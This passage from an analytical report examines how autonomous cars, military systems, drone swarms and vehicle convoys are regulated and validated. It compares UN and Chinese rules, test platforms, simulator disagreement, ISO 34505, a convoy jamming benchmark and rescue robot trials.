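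Passing a few fixed tests is also weaker evidence about a machine than about a person. A driving examiner who sees a learner stop for a pedestrian in a blue coat can assume that the learner would stop for one in a red coat. People share abilities that make such conclusions reasonable, but a camera system may have learned to rely on the coat's colour. And once manufacturers know the tests, they can tune their cars to pass them.

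This flexibility means that authorities have to use more judgement. Even the benchmark, a competent and careful driver, is open to interpretation. Draft guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lets manufacturers explain how they apply it and does not favour any one approach. They may compare the car with a model of a good driver, or define good behaviour directly.

The choice can decide the result. Take Waymo's benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, and suppose that careful drivers cover 80 per cent of the miles but have only half of the crashes. Their rate is

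3.77 × 0.5 / 0.8 ≈ 2.4 crashes per million miles.

A car with a rate of 3 would be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than a careful one. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is lower than both drivers' rates, but a competitor with a higher rate might pass or fail depending on which drivers the authority accepts for comparison.

Under mutual recognition, a car that one authority approves on a weak safety case can reach many other markets. When Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on approval authorities' powers also applied to countries that receive a vehicle approved elsewhere, the British delegate answered that it applied only to the authority that grants the approval.

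A common guidance document should reduce such differences, but it will probably arrive after Regulation No. 185 takes effect. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the possible adoption date, about two months too late. British experts have also found that some requirements lack matching assessment provisions, and vice versa. They consider the definition of a "critical occurrence", which manufacturers must report, logically inconsistent. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, rightly calls the rules a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology".

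The United States has no federal safety rule for autonomous cars. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), NHTSA is preparing new voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases and work zones, and will take comments until at least July 2027. The federal government can act through recalls after a fault appears, and states such as California can restrict where the cars drive.

### China's more detailed standard

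China published its first mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. It builds on the UN technical regulation but adds detail, according to *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* (2026) from SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards.

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | GB 44721-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Date of effect | End of January 2027, unless too many countries object | 1 July 2027 for new types, 1 July 2028 for all types |
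| Benchmark | A competent and careful human driver | A competent and attentive human driver |
| Check on the company | Audit of its safety management system | Review of its safety capability |
| Main document | Safety case | Safety dossier |
| Scenarios | Mainly the manufacturer's own analysis, which the authority audits | Requirements for particular scenarios, with tests suited to Chinese traffic |
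| Tests | Simulation, track and road tests by the manufacturer, with confirmatory tests where required | The same three kinds by the manufacturer, followed by third-party tests |

The rules for a driver who does not respond to a takeover request show the difference. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the Chinese standard, a Level 3 car must then be able to change lanes and should aim to stop at the roadside without blocking traffic. If a severe failure makes that unsafe, it must at least stop within its own lane. It must also switch on its hazard lights, and automated driving may not be reactivated until the powertrain has been restarted. An independent tester can check this by sitting in the car and ignoring its requests to take over.

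The UN rules have a similar concept, the "mitigated risk condition". In October 2026, British experts were still listing open questions about its definition, including what should happen after the car reaches it.

SESEC presents the Chinese approach as a way to set a legal minimum for safety, make manufacturers accountable and reduce uncertainty about what the authorities expect. China's delegate to the UN working party said the extra provisions also fitted the country's regulatory system. But a detailed rule may suit current cars better than future ones, and foreign manufacturers have to pay for further tests.

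Third-party tests are mainly useful for checking whether a manufacturer's own results are believable, because they cover too few scenarios to find rare faults reliably. If a fault affects one scenario in 100, an independent laboratory that runs 100 random scenarios has a 63 per cent chance of seeing it (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). For a fault that affects one in 1,000, the chance is less than 10 per cent.

The two approaches overlap a good deal. China also examines the company and its safety dossier, while the EU's existing approval rules, published on EUR-Lex, already include parameters for traffic scenarios. Neither regulation is in force yet, so nobody can compare their effects on crashes.

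### Weapons and adaptive enemies

The US Department of Defense buys and operates its own equipment, so no outside authority grants its weapons a type approval. Its Directive 3000.09 (January 2023) requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for rigorous verification and validation, and for realistic tests that include enemies who adapt. Senior officials must approve some kinds of autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. Other kinds are exempt from these approvals, such as certain systems that defend a base or ship under human supervision. The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it would not cover a team of vehicles that only searches for mines.

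The kind of evidence used for road vehicles would not be enough for military systems, mainly because an enemy will try to make them fail. The developer of a driverless car can estimate how often other drivers cut in, because those drivers are not trying to defeat the car. If a decoy fools a weapon in 1 per cent of tests because testers rarely use that decoy, the enemy may find out and use it every time. The failure rate in battle could then be much higher than 1 per cent. Military testers therefore need people who actively look for weaknesses, and they have to repeat the work as the enemy learns.

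Secrecy makes outside review of weapons harder. A carmaker can use crash data from public roads and compare its methods with a competitor's, but armed forces rarely publish how their weapons fail. The officials who approve a weapon belong to the organisation that wants to use it, although the Pentagon's test director reviews major programmes separately.

### What a software update does to an approval

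An approval applies to the system that the authority examined. According to a document on artificial intelligence in vehicles that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, regulated safety systems do not keep learning while they drive. Developers retrain them elsewhere, and must then verify and validate the new version, have it assessed again, and distribute it under UN Regulation No. 156, which covers software updates.

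It is difficult to decide how large a change needs a full assessment. The UN working group left "system updates and thresholds" for later work, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Suppose a developer releases software every two weeks and an approval takes three months. If every release needed a new approval, customers' cars would run software about six releases old, with faults that engineers had since repaired. Without any new approvals, the software in use would soon differ substantially from the version that was assessed.

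A well-organised safety case helps, because it shows which claims depend on the changed part. Suppose the office robot gets new lidar software. The developers have to repeat the tests of the robot approaching doors, but they can keep the brake test results. If the new software takes 0.2 seconds longer to recognise a door, however, the robot travels another 20 centimetres before it starts to brake, so the stopping distance in the safety case also has to change. Checking only whether the robot still detects doors would miss this delay.

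This kind of sorting is much harder for an end-to-end driving model. Retraining the model to handle roadworks could also change how it responds to cyclists, and no separate component stays unchanged. The developer then has to rely on large numbers of repeated tests.

Even a repair needs evidence from new situations. An authority that had checked Waymo's construction-zone update only against the earlier incidents could easily have approved it. The Pentagon's directive requires new verification and testing when a weapon changes after its initial operational tests. This includes regression tests, which check that functions that worked before still work. Passing them does not show that an update has solved the problem in unfamiliar situations.

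The European Commission proposed in October 2026 that the UN rules spell out how findings from vehicles on the road should lead to corrections and a review of the approval. This would give authorities a clearer basis for reopening an approval when monitoring shows that the safety case was wrong.

### Groups with different makers and owners

None of these regimes approves groups of systems that have different makers and owners. The UN and Chinese rules approve types of vehicle, one manufacturer's product at a time. SACE covers how a single system interacts with others, but Hawkins and colleagues exclude the additional problems that arise when systems collaborate. If the Pentagon buys a swarm as one weapon, it could presumably review the swarm as one system, but that review would not show how the swarm works with an ally's drones. In *Embracing autonomy in the land domain*, Ferguson (2026)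 describes the problem for armies as how to validate the many systems on the market "and then make them work together".

The UN working group lists connectivity and remote assistance among the matters the original texts do not address. A manufacturer must still show that its car is safe and secure against cyberattack, whether or not the car receives messages. But there is no common requirement for what a message between vehicles must mean, how late it may arrive, or what the receiver should do when the message is wrong.

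A convoy lorry might report that it has made room when it has only received the order to do so. Its maker and the maker of the leading lorry may each have a safety case that is sound on its own assumptions, and both lorries may be approved. If a third lorry then moves into a gap that is too short, each maker can blame the other's message, and the company that assembled the convoy may have had no access to either safety case.

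Recent proposals address parts of this problem. The European Commission has suggested dividing duties more clearly between manufacturers and operators. It also wants a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, which would help when many cars with the same software stop at once. Britain has considered letting authorities approve a driving system as a separate unit, so that one supplier could sell it to several carmakers without a full assessment each time. Its paper warns that the supplier might withhold information from the carmaker and that legal responsibility could become unclear. These proposals concern a company's own fleet or the parts of one vehicle, not the relationship between different companies' vehicles.

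Testing every combination of lorries would be impractical. With ten makers, there are 100 ways to choose the leading and following lorries in a pair, and 10,000 ways to make up a convoy of four. If each maker has three software versions on the road, the number of possible four-lorry convoys rises to 810,000. An authority would need requirements for the messages that lorries exchange, so that it could check each lorry against them without testing it with every partner.

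Somebody would also have to keep any approval of the group up to date. If each of the ten makers updates its software once a month, the convoy's software changes about every three days. Under the present rules, each maker must consider whether its update affects its own approval, but nobody has to check whether the convoy as a whole is still safe.

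## Why is there no common experimental framework for cooperating systems?

An authority that wanted to check lorries from ten makers against the same message requirements would need comparable test results, but most laboratories now build their own tests. A common experimental framework would give them shared simulators, interfaces, scenarios, measurements and procedures. *SwarmBox* (Lee, Lee and Kim, 2026) states that no standardised framework exists for developing and testing drone swarms at scale. Convoy researchers make similar complaints.

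### What laboratories would have to agree on

For a team of drones that searches for a missing person, a framework would have to settle at least the following.

| Part of the framework | What it has to settle |
|---|---|
| Vehicle model | How fast the drones fly, how long their batteries last, how often their cameras miss a person |
| Communications | How far messages travel, how late they arrive, when they get lost |
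| Environment | Terrain, trees, wind and light |
| Interfaces | What information the search program receives and which commands it can give |
| Measurements | When the clock starts and stops, and how to count failed searches |
| Data format | Units, coordinates and clocks in the recorded data |

An invented example shows what happens without such agreement. Two drones share 40 sectors. When a drone finishes a sector, it sends the same message five times within five seconds, and the other drone skips that sector if it receives any copy. Two laboratories test the drones' program, and both report "30 per cent message loss".

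The first laboratory's simulator drops each copy independently, so the chance of losing all five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 per cent. The drones hardly ever repeat a sector. Each sector takes a minute, and the clock stops when a camera sees the person, after 10.5 minutes on average.

In the second laboratory, hills block the radio link completely for several minutes at a time, 30 per cent of the time overall. If one copy is lost, the other four usually are too, so the second drone repeats about 30 per cent of the sectors. The two drones therefore make 40 × 1.3 = 52 sector searches instead of 40, or 26 each. They are also slower, at 75 seconds per sector. The clock stops only when both drones have the whole area marked as searched, which takes 26 × 1.25 = 32.5 minutes.

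The program is the same, but one result is three times the other. The stopping rule alone raises the time from 10.5 to 20 minutes, the radio model raises it to 26, and the slower drones account for the rest. If a third laboratory reports 15 minutes for a new program, nobody can tell whether the new program is better.

Published studies also differ in how they disrupt communication. In *A Distributed Multi-Robot Framework for Exploration, Information Acquisition and Consensus* (2023), a randomly chosen share of 20 simulated robots neither communicates nor takes measurements at each step, so the results mix the effects of two kinds of failure. *MEF-Explore* (2025) cuts off all communication between the robots. *Enabling Large-scale Heterogeneous Collaboration with Opportunistic Communications* (2023) delays messages at random and lets only one robot transmit at a time, while *Rapid and High-Fidelity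 Subsurface Exploration with Multiple Aerial Robots* (2020) limits the data rate between two robots in a cave. All four found that poorer communication slowed at least some teams. Each method may suit its own study, but because the methods differ, the results cannot be compared to determine which team copes best.

### Evidence of fragmentation

Lee and colleagues tried to reuse a widely cited flocking program that had been used to fly 30 drones outdoors and whose code had been published. The code was spread over two abandoned repositories and ran only on an old simulator, so they had to build a two-computer testbed to reproduce the original set-up. They then rewrote the connection to the drones for different flight-control software. When a drone misbehaved, they could not easily tell whether the fault was in the flocking rules, the new connection or the drone's own controls. After fixing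 the fault, they still could not show that their version improved on the original, because the flight software and hardware were different.

In *Designing UAV Swarm Experiments*, Phadke, Medrano and colleagues (2023) planned five series of drone experiments and found no simulator that suited them all. They used MATLAB for simple flocking, OMNeT++ for radio networks, and mainly Webots and CoppeliaSim for three-dimensional scenes. This is one team's experience, and the team was presenting its own remedy.

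Phadke and colleagues also list 26 notable swarm studies from 2021 to 2023. Eleven used the simulator Gazebo, seven MATLAB, four CoppeliaSim, four OMNeT++ and two ARGoS, and two of the studies used two of these tools. Even the eleven Gazebo studies may not be comparable, since each team can choose its own drone model and wind conditions. Other researchers write simulators for single projects, and these are hard to reuse.

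In *ConvoyNext*, Maghsoumi and Fallah (2025) compare nine platforms for cooperative driving, including their own. They describe the other two that use real-world testing as powerful but "proprietary or inflexible". Only ConvoyNext has every feature in the comparison, but its developers chose the features, so the comparison is better evidence that many separate platforms exist than that one of them is best.

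New platforms keep appearing. In August 2026, *VirTooS* listed several toolkits for teams of robots, all based on the Robot Operating System, and introduced another.

### Three platforms for convoys

Xu, Guo and colleagues (2021) built OpenCDA to replace the one-off simulations that made studies of cooperative driving "not comparable". It connects two existing simulators: CARLA, which represents individual cars and their sensors in detail, and SUMO, which represents the surrounding traffic. A configuration file describes the scenario, and researchers can replace a standard program, such as the one that plans lane changes, with their own by altering one line.

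In one OpenCDA test, a car had to join a platoon from a slip road. One method picked the nearest platoon member to merge behind. Joining took 13.5 seconds (the text of the paper gives 13.1), and the gap to the car behind fell below 0.2 seconds. A second method, which also considered speeds and nearby traffic, took 9.9 seconds and kept the gap above 0.6 seconds. Everything else was the same, so the comparison is fair for that merge. But every message arrives in this version of OpenCDA, so the test cannot show which method works better over a poor radio link.

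Burns, Fallah and colleagues (2024) tested real vehicles in *OpenConvoy*. Their platform divides a cooperative driving program into replaceable parts that decide when to send a message, whose messages to keep, how far apart to drive, and how to steer and set the speed. The rest of the software is the same on every vehicle. The vehicles exchange positions and speeds in a standard car-industry message format.

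The experiments used three model vehicles of two sizes. Both followers kept to the leader's path fairly well with up to 20 per cent of messages lost. At 60 per cent, the first follower lost the path and led the second off it. Burns and colleagues warn that their sample was small and some of their graphs were noisy.

ConvoyNext came from the same university a year later, with two of the same authors. Three model vehicles drove round an oval of 8 by 4 metres. The table gives the gap error that the vehicles stayed within 95 per cent of the time over five laps. (The paper's table omits the unit, but its text indicates centimetres.)

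| Messages lost | Gap error | Speed difference within the convoy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 cm | 0.10 m/s |
| 10% | 22 cm | 0.15 m/s |
| 40% | 146 cm | 0.34 m/s |
| 50% | 188 cm | 0.40 m/s |

The target gap was only 20 centimetres, so an error of 188 probably means that a follower had dropped far behind or left the path. The trend is clear, but the test covers only one kind of message loss. The vehicles sent ten messages a second. If the software dropped each message independently, as the fixed percentages suggest, the chance of losing the next 20 at 50 per cent loss is about one in a million. The convoy would therefore almost never have gone two seconds without a message, as it might in a tunnel.

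The results of the three platforms are hard to compare, even though all three tested platoons.

| | OpenCDA | OpenConvoy | ConvoyNext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Five simulated cars | Three models, at 1:10 and 1:6 scale | Three models, at 1:6 scale |
| Speed | 25–30 m/s in the first platoon test | 1–2 m/s | 1–2 m/s |
| Target gap | 0.6 s (15–18 m at those speeds) | 15 m | 20 cm |
| Messages lost | None | 0–60% | 0–50% |

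OpenConvoy and ConvoyNext share a laboratory and much of their software design, but their results are not comparable because their target gaps differ so much. At 1 to 2 metres per second, a follower at OpenConvoy's target gap takes 7.5 to 15 seconds to reach the leader's current position, while a follower at ConvoyNext's takes 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. A message half a second late would hardly matter in the first convoy but could cause a collision in the second.

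### Drones and simulated networks

SwarmBox separates the swarm's decisions from the drones that carry them out. A researcher writes the decision rules and lists in a file how many drones there are and which drone controls which. A translation layer turns general commands, such as "go to this point", into commands for a particular flight controller. Switching to another controller should then require a new translation layer but no change to the rules. After a flight, SwarmBox combines all the drones' logs on one timeline.

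The combined log can reveal faults that a single drone misses. In a simulation with nine drones, Lee and colleagues made one drone's satellite position drift by a metre per second. The drone's flight controller never detected the error, but the combined log showed it after about three seconds.

In an outdoor test, four drones flew in formation, with the leader following a circle of 9 metres radius. The same program had already flown the mission in simulation, and the real paths differed from the simulated ones by an average (root mean square) of 9 to 25 centimetres. This close match is good evidence about flight, but the test is weak evidence about communication between drones because the ground station passed the leader's position to the followers to keep network noise low.

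Lee and colleagues also moved three existing swarm programs to SwarmBox. The flocking program shrank from 7,692 lines of code to 335. Most of the deleted code handled physics and graphics, which SwarmBox supplies, but the flocking rules also shrank, from 1,582 lines to 291. The published flight paths show that the new version flocks, but Lee and colleagues report no numerical comparison with the original. All three programs ran inside a central controller, although their rules were meant for drones that decide separately. A new program that outperforms the SwarmBox versions might therefore not outperform the originals.

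The largest comparison on SwarmBox tested nine ways to share out 100 parcels among five simulated drones, on 20 random maps. Lee and colleagues chose as the winner the method that gives each drone a new parcel when it becomes free and delivers the nearest parcels first. Customers waited 171 seconds on average, compared with 195 when the parcels were in random order. But with random order, the drones finished all the deliveries slightly sooner, in 395 seconds instead of 399. A common platform provides both figures, but people still have to agree on which matters more.

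Other projects concentrate on the network. *5G-NetBotSim* (2026) connects Gazebo and the Robot Operating System to working 5G software, so a simulated robot's messages pass through much of the same processing as a real robot's. Researchers can then trace a late movement to a particular network delay. The published experiments used only two robots.

*aerial-autonomy-stack* (2026) runs a simulated swarm on one laptop and gives each drone its own network address. The drones can exchange information only through defined channels, which prevents one from reading another's true position directly, a danger in any federation. However, separate addresses alone do not reproduce lost or late messages.

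### Connecting small testbeds

None of these projects lets one laboratory run its program on another's vehicles. *Small-Scale Testbeds for Connected and Automated Vehicles and Robot Swarms* (Xu, Betz and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this, in a roadmap that grew out of a 2024 workshop on testbeds with model cars and small robots. *A Survey on Small-Scale Testbeds for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) compared 23 such testbeds on 62 characteristics.

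The proposal relies on an abstraction layer, a program that connects a driving program to a testbed. The driving program requests each car's position and speed in a standard form, and the layer converts measurements from the local equipment into that form. It then converts the driving program's plan into instructions that the local cars can follow.

Xu, Betz and colleagues tried this on two testbeds, the CPM Lab and IDS³C, whose cars differ in size and design. The same driving program guided three cars through the same kind of junction on both. The layer added a few milliseconds to each control cycle, and a complete cycle took less than 40 milliseconds. A model car travelling at 1 metre per second moves less than 4 centimetres in that time.

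This shows that a program can move between laboratories unchanged and still run fast enough. The published measurements cover computing time, so they don't show whether the cars kept similar distances or took similar paths in the two places. Testing that would require agreement on what to measure. The roadmap suggests several measures, including lost messages, collision rates and the smallest distance between vehicles, but only as examples.

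Xu, Betz and colleagues regard connected testbeds as a long-term aim. In the meantime, they recommend remote access, shared code and documentation, and software packaged for easy installation.

### A Chinese plan for swarm test standards

He, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Research on the Comprehensive Test Standard for UAV Swarm*, start from written standards instead of software. They work at the China Aero-Polytechnology Establishment, and their purpose is largely military. They write that test methods and procedures for drone swarms are not yet uniform, and propose 21 categories of standard:

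- four basic categories, for terminology, test documents, quality management and the qualifications of test organisations
- three for the test process, which cover procedures, the handling of prototypes and the acceptance of data
- eleven technical categories, such as launch and recovery, radio networks, formation flight, joint attack and emergent behaviour
- three for support, which cover test sites, equipment and staff.

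The tests would combine real drones, simulators with human operators, and computer models. Shared software would connect them, much as in the federations for underwater vehicles.

The plan covers matters that the research platforms mostly leave out, such as who is qualified to run a test and when to accept its data. But it is an outline of standards that do not exist yet. It has a category for emergent behaviour but gives no way to measure it, and it reports no experiments. He and colleagues class a swarm of fewer than 64 drones as small, so even SwarmBox's largest simulations, with 36 drones, would count as small.

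### Technical causes

Some of the fragmentation has good technical reasons. A model of how air flows around each propeller helps when drones fly close together, but it would waste computing time in a study of radio networks. Phadke and colleagues left detailed graphics out of their early experiments for this reason. Xu, Guo and colleagues likewise advise against simulating every sensor in a study that looks only at traffic flow.

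Timing becomes harder as the group grows. SwarmBox stopped at 36 simulated drones because the desktop computer could no longer give the simulated sensors enough computing time, and the drones lost track of their own positions. Real drones would not have had this fault, since each carries its own computer. A laboratory with a faster machine could get a different result from the same program.

Radio is a particular difficulty because every pair of robots may have a different connection. A group of *n* robots has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 630 for 36 drones and 130,816 for 512, so researchers use simplified models of communication. *BotNet* (2021), which presents a simulator for comparing these models, lists studies in which robots can communicate with their nearest neighbours, with any robot they can see, or with all robots within a fixed distance. The fixed-distance model is probably the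 most common, but the distances are inconsistent and do not come from real radios.

### Institutional causes

Laboratories stop the clock at different moments and record data in different formats. Technical difficulty does not explain these differences, since agreeing on a common practice would take time, money and someone with a reason to organise it, but almost no computing power.

Researchers get credit for a new algorithm more readily than for maintaining an old program, and the abandoned flocking code is one result. Companies drop tools too. Phadke and colleagues note that Microsoft had archived its drone simulator AirSim. The 2024 survey of testbeds lists sustainability as a continuing challenge. Xu, Betz and colleagues suggest that competitions and funding programmes could require participants to publish their code, but publication alone would not have saved the flocking program, because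 somebody also has to pay for maintenance.

Secrecy limits how much military work can contribute to a common framework. The test network that He and colleagues propose would run partly over China's defence network, with encryption, so a foreign university could hardly connect its drones to it.

Regulation also differs between countries and kinds of vehicle. Safety rules and limited Wi-Fi range restricted Lee and colleagues to four drones outdoors. In the United States, drones must broadcast their identity, so Phadke and colleagues recommend adding the required transmitter to simulated drones. A laboratory in a country without this requirement might leave it out. The authorities for roads, aircraft and ships also ask for different evidence, which gives developers little reason to build one framework for all three.

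The institutional causes are probably easier to remove. Laboratories will adopt shared software when it saves them work, as they did with the Robot Operating System. The problem remains because, as Lee and colleagues point out, that system lacks built-in support for swarms, and each project has to write its own program for combining the logs.

### Would one framework spread its own mistakes?

If every laboratory used the same simulator, an error in it would affect all their results, and their agreement would look like confirmation. This is a serious objection to sharing one simulator, because different simulators do give different results for the same software. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) examined whether tests of driver-assistance software gave consistent results in two industrial simulators, which earlier research on simulation-based testing had not done. *Simulator Ensembles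 for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) reports that in most cases, later studies could not reproduce in one simulator the failures they had found in another.

In one of its examples, the same lane-keeping program drove the same road in three simulators. It failed in Donkey and BeamNG but not in Udacity. If Udacity had been the common simulator, nobody would have seen the failure. Engineers can't tell from this disagreement which simulator is right, but it gives them a reason to try that road with a real car.

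Using several simulators also means more false alarms to investigate. If three independent simulators each give a false alarm in 10 per cent of tests, at least one will do so in 27 per cent (1 − 0.9³). Investigating these alarms is still preferable to having every laboratory miss a fault.

The objection is much weaker against a framework that shares interfaces and definitions but lets each laboratory keep its own simulator. The two laboratories in the drone search could agree to model the radio link as down for 30 per cent of the time, in outages averaging three minutes, and to stop the clock when the operator receives the person's position. They would still calculate flight, wind and camera errors in their own ways. If one then got 20 minutes and the other 30, the gap would point to a difference between those models worth investigating.

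Shared interfaces can spread mistakes too. If the common format records whether a message arrived but not when, no laboratory that relies on it can detect that a convoy brakes too late because its messages are slow. An agreed radio model that never includes long outages would likewise hide failures caused by such outages. Laboratories would need to be able to extend the format and occasionally compare the radio model with recordings from real vehicles.

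## Should autonomous systems be validated on standard scenarios?

Laboratories that share interfaces and a radio model still have to decide which situations to test. One option is to test every developer's system on the same set of standard scenarios.

The market for drone detectors, which police forces and airports use to spot intruding drones, shows the problems that arise without a standard set of scenarios. Geert De Cubber, a roboticist at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, told Janes (2023) that several companies claimed their products detected 90 or 95 per cent of drones. He called these claims "worthless" because no standard test existed. One company might have tested its detector on large drones over an empty field at noon, and another on small drones over a city at dusk. Police forces and other agencies ran their own trials, but *Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems* (2025)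 reports that these were very costly and that the results did not transfer easily to other places.

If every detector faced the same drones on the same routes, buyers could compare their results directly, developers could repeat the test after a software change, and another laboratory could check the result. Studies of attacks on vehicle convoys are often difficult to replicate because research groups make slightly different assumptions and sometimes leave out necessary details, according to Malik, Sangchoolie and Karlsson (2025) in *A Security Benchmarking Approach for Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Applications*.

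A standard test can also set a minimum requirement. Canada has adopted standard robot tests nationwide for its bomb technicians, according to American Security Today, although its minimum applies to the people who operate the robots. Standard tests could let authorities accept one another's results, so a Spanish police force could rely on a Belgian test of a detector, much as the UN rules will let countries accept each other's approvals of cars.

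### What a standard has to fix

A standard test needs at least a logical scenario, which gives a range for each parameter. "The robot waits at a door" is too vague, and a single door with a single customer is too narrow. The logical scenario is one of the four levels of detail described earlier, which Ničković (2026) traces to the PEGASUS project in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic*. For the delivery robot, it might contain the following (with invented values):

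| Part of the standard | Example | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting conditions | The robot stands 3 metres from a closed door | One laboratory starts it in the doorway, another across the street |
| Parameter ranges | The door is 95–140 cm wide, and a customer opens it 1–10 seconds after the robot arrives | Developers test only wide doors |
| Behaviour of others | The customer walks straight out and does not step round the robot | A polite simulated customer avoids every conflict |
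| Measurements | An overhead camera measures the free width ten times a second | The robot's own camera misses the doorway and records no violation |
| Pass rule | The free width never stays below 90 cm for a full five seconds in any of 100 runs | One developer reports the average width, another the smallest |

For cooperating systems, "others" includes the partners, so a convoy standard has to specify what program the other lorries run. If every candidate drives with the same reference partner, the results are comparable, but a buyer can learn little from them about how the lorry will drive with the partners it meets on the road.

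### The ISO standard of 2025

ISO 34505 is an international standard for turning driving scenarios into tests. ISO published it in June 2025 (ISO, 2025), and China's industry ministry announced the release in July (China Daily, *China-led intl standard for autonomous driving test scenarios released*, 2025). Experts from China and Germany led the project, which began in September 2022. The motives were partly commercial. A Chinese car industry official quoted by Huang in *ISO Issues Self-Driving Test Standard After China-Led Project* said that an advantage in setting standards would help the country's carmakers abroad.

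The standard applies to automated driving at Level 3 and above. It covers the whole test process:

1. Developers compare the scenarios with the system's requirements, its operating domain and the aims of the tests. They then select scenarios and put them in order of priority.
2. They extend each selected scenario to a test case, which has an identifier, an objective, inputs, steps, a test platform and expected results.
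3. They monitor each test as it runs. Afterwards they compare what happened with what they had specified and, for virtual tests, evaluate whether the simulation was valid.
4. They consider how often the situation occurs in reality and how much the completed tests cover.

Criteria for evaluating test cases include a scenario's frequency, criticality and complexity. How scenarios rank can depend on the weight developers give each criterion. Suppose a closed freeway lane scores 1 for frequency, 5 for criticality and 4 for complexity, while an ordinary cut-in scores 5, 3 and 1. With equal weights, the closed lane ranks first, by 10 points to 9. If frequency counts double, the cut-in ranks first, by 14 to 11.

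ISO's published table of contents for ISO 34505 lists no catalogue of scenarios with pass marks, so two carmakers could both follow the standard and test different situations. The standard makes recommendations on coverage, whereas most of its other parts set requirements. *Methodology for Test Case Allocation based on a Formalized ODD* (2025) says that its series lacks detail in some areas and suggests filling the gaps with a general software-testing standard. An authority can use ISO 34505 to check how a carmaker chose its tests, but to compare two cars it would also need agreed scenarios and measures.

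### Four convoy controllers under jamming

Malik and colleagues, from the Swedish research institute RISE and Chalmers University of Technology, created a benchmark with a fixed scenario and fixed measures. It tests what happens to a convoy when an attacker fills its radio channel with noise.

Four identical simulated vehicles follow one another on a flat, single-lane road at up to 100 kilometres per hour, with gaps set to 5 metres. The leader speeds up and slows down in a wave that repeats every five seconds. Each attack begins at one of 13 moments spread over one wave, lasts one of 11 durations and has one of 25 noise levels, which gives 3,575 attacks in total. Every controller is tested against all of them.

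The main measure is the number of severe outcomes. A run is severe if vehicles collide or if one brakes harder than 5 m/s², which the researchers treat as the limit of comfortable braking.

| Controller | Runs with a collision | Runs with hard braking only | All severe outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ploeg | 0 | 9 | 9 (0.3%) |
| P1 | 1,475 | 0 | 1,475 (41.3%) |
| Flatbed | 1,238 | 526 | 1,764 (49.3%) |

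Flatbed comes last by this measure, yet Malik and colleagues call P1 the most vulnerable. Both rankings are defensible. P1 collided more often, while vehicles with Flatbed sometimes braked hard enough to avoid a collision.

The top ranking also depends on the measure. Without an attack, no vehicle braked harder than 1.53 m/s². Under attack, vehicles braked harder than that in 99 per cent of runs with Consensus and 80 per cent with Ploeg, so passengers who care about comfort might prefer Ploeg.

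P1 fails because each vehicle keeps carrying out the last command it received. If jamming starts while the convoy is accelerating, the followers continue to accelerate. The leader's acceleration in this wave peaks at about 1.7 m/s², and a follower stuck at that value would close a 5-metre gap in roughly three seconds. This fits the finding that severe outcomes hardly increased once attacks lasted longer than four seconds.

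The benchmark score does not account for how much road space the vehicles use. According to Malik and colleagues, Consensus needs larger gaps than controllers that rely mainly on radio, so fewer vehicles fit on the road. A controller that kept vehicles 200 metres apart would probably get a perfect score, although vehicles that far apart would hardly form a convoy. Reporting the average gap next to the severe outcomes would show this trade-off.

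The benchmark counts every combination of timing, duration and noise equally, but real attackers would favour some over others, so the 41 per cent for P1 is not the probability that a jammed convoy will crash. Malik and colleagues also warn that a different radio model, or a convoy at constant speed, could change the results. The benchmark is still useful for comparing the four controllers, because all of them faced the same attacks.

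### A shipwreck and an earthquake

Such repetition is much harder outdoors. *Operational validation of robots for risky environments* (Doroftei, Matos and colleagues) describes two common ways to test rescue robots. In strict tests, such as those of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), each robot crosses the same artificial obstacles. The measurements are accurate, but the course is often very different from a real disaster. Competitions are more realistic, but a change in the weather or one broken part can decide the result.

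The European project ICARUS looked for a compromise. Rescue workers and developers spent a week together working out how robots would be useful. The project turned the results into ten scenarios, nine of them with robots. Each scenario has a story, a list of abilities to check and a score sheet. In one, a drone follows a person in the water and sends the position to an unmanned boat. The boat stops at a safe distance of 50 metres and launches a small motorised capsule, which the drone guides to the person. The capsule then inflates a life raft. The score sheet includes the percentage of victims rescued, the speed of each vehicle and the number of people needed to operate the vehicles.

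*Operational Validation of Search and Rescue Robots* (De Cubber, Doroftei and colleagues, 2017) reports the results of two large trials the project staged in 2015. At sea near Lisbon, the robots responded to a simulated ferry explosion and demonstrated 71 of 84 planned capabilities. The project had also set three target levels for each of 66 measures. The robots reached the highest level, "breakthrough", on 36 measures, the middle level on 18 and the minimum on 11, and missed the minimum on one.

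The land trial, a simulated earthquake, took place in Belgium on 4 September 2015, according to ICARUS. In this trial, 47 per cent of the measures and capabilities reached the breakthrough level, 33 per cent the middle level and 12 per cent the minimum. De Cubber and colleagues do not account for the remaining 8 per cent.

The realistic setting revealed problems that an obstacle course would not have revealed. Crowded radio frequencies in the harbour delayed the set-up. The ferry blocked the radio link to two boats behind it, so a plane had to relay their signals. That plane could find groups of people in the water but not count them, so the rescuers needed a second, lower-flying drone to decide how much help to send.

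The compromise gives up most of the repetition that strict tests provide. De Cubber and colleagues report which targets the robots reached, but not how often they would reach them again. If a capsule reaches its victims in its only attempt, the lower limit for its true success rate is 2.5 per cent by the earlier formula for repeated successes. Some realism was also missing because, for legal and safety reasons, one of the "unmanned" boats always had a person on board and could not run at full speed.

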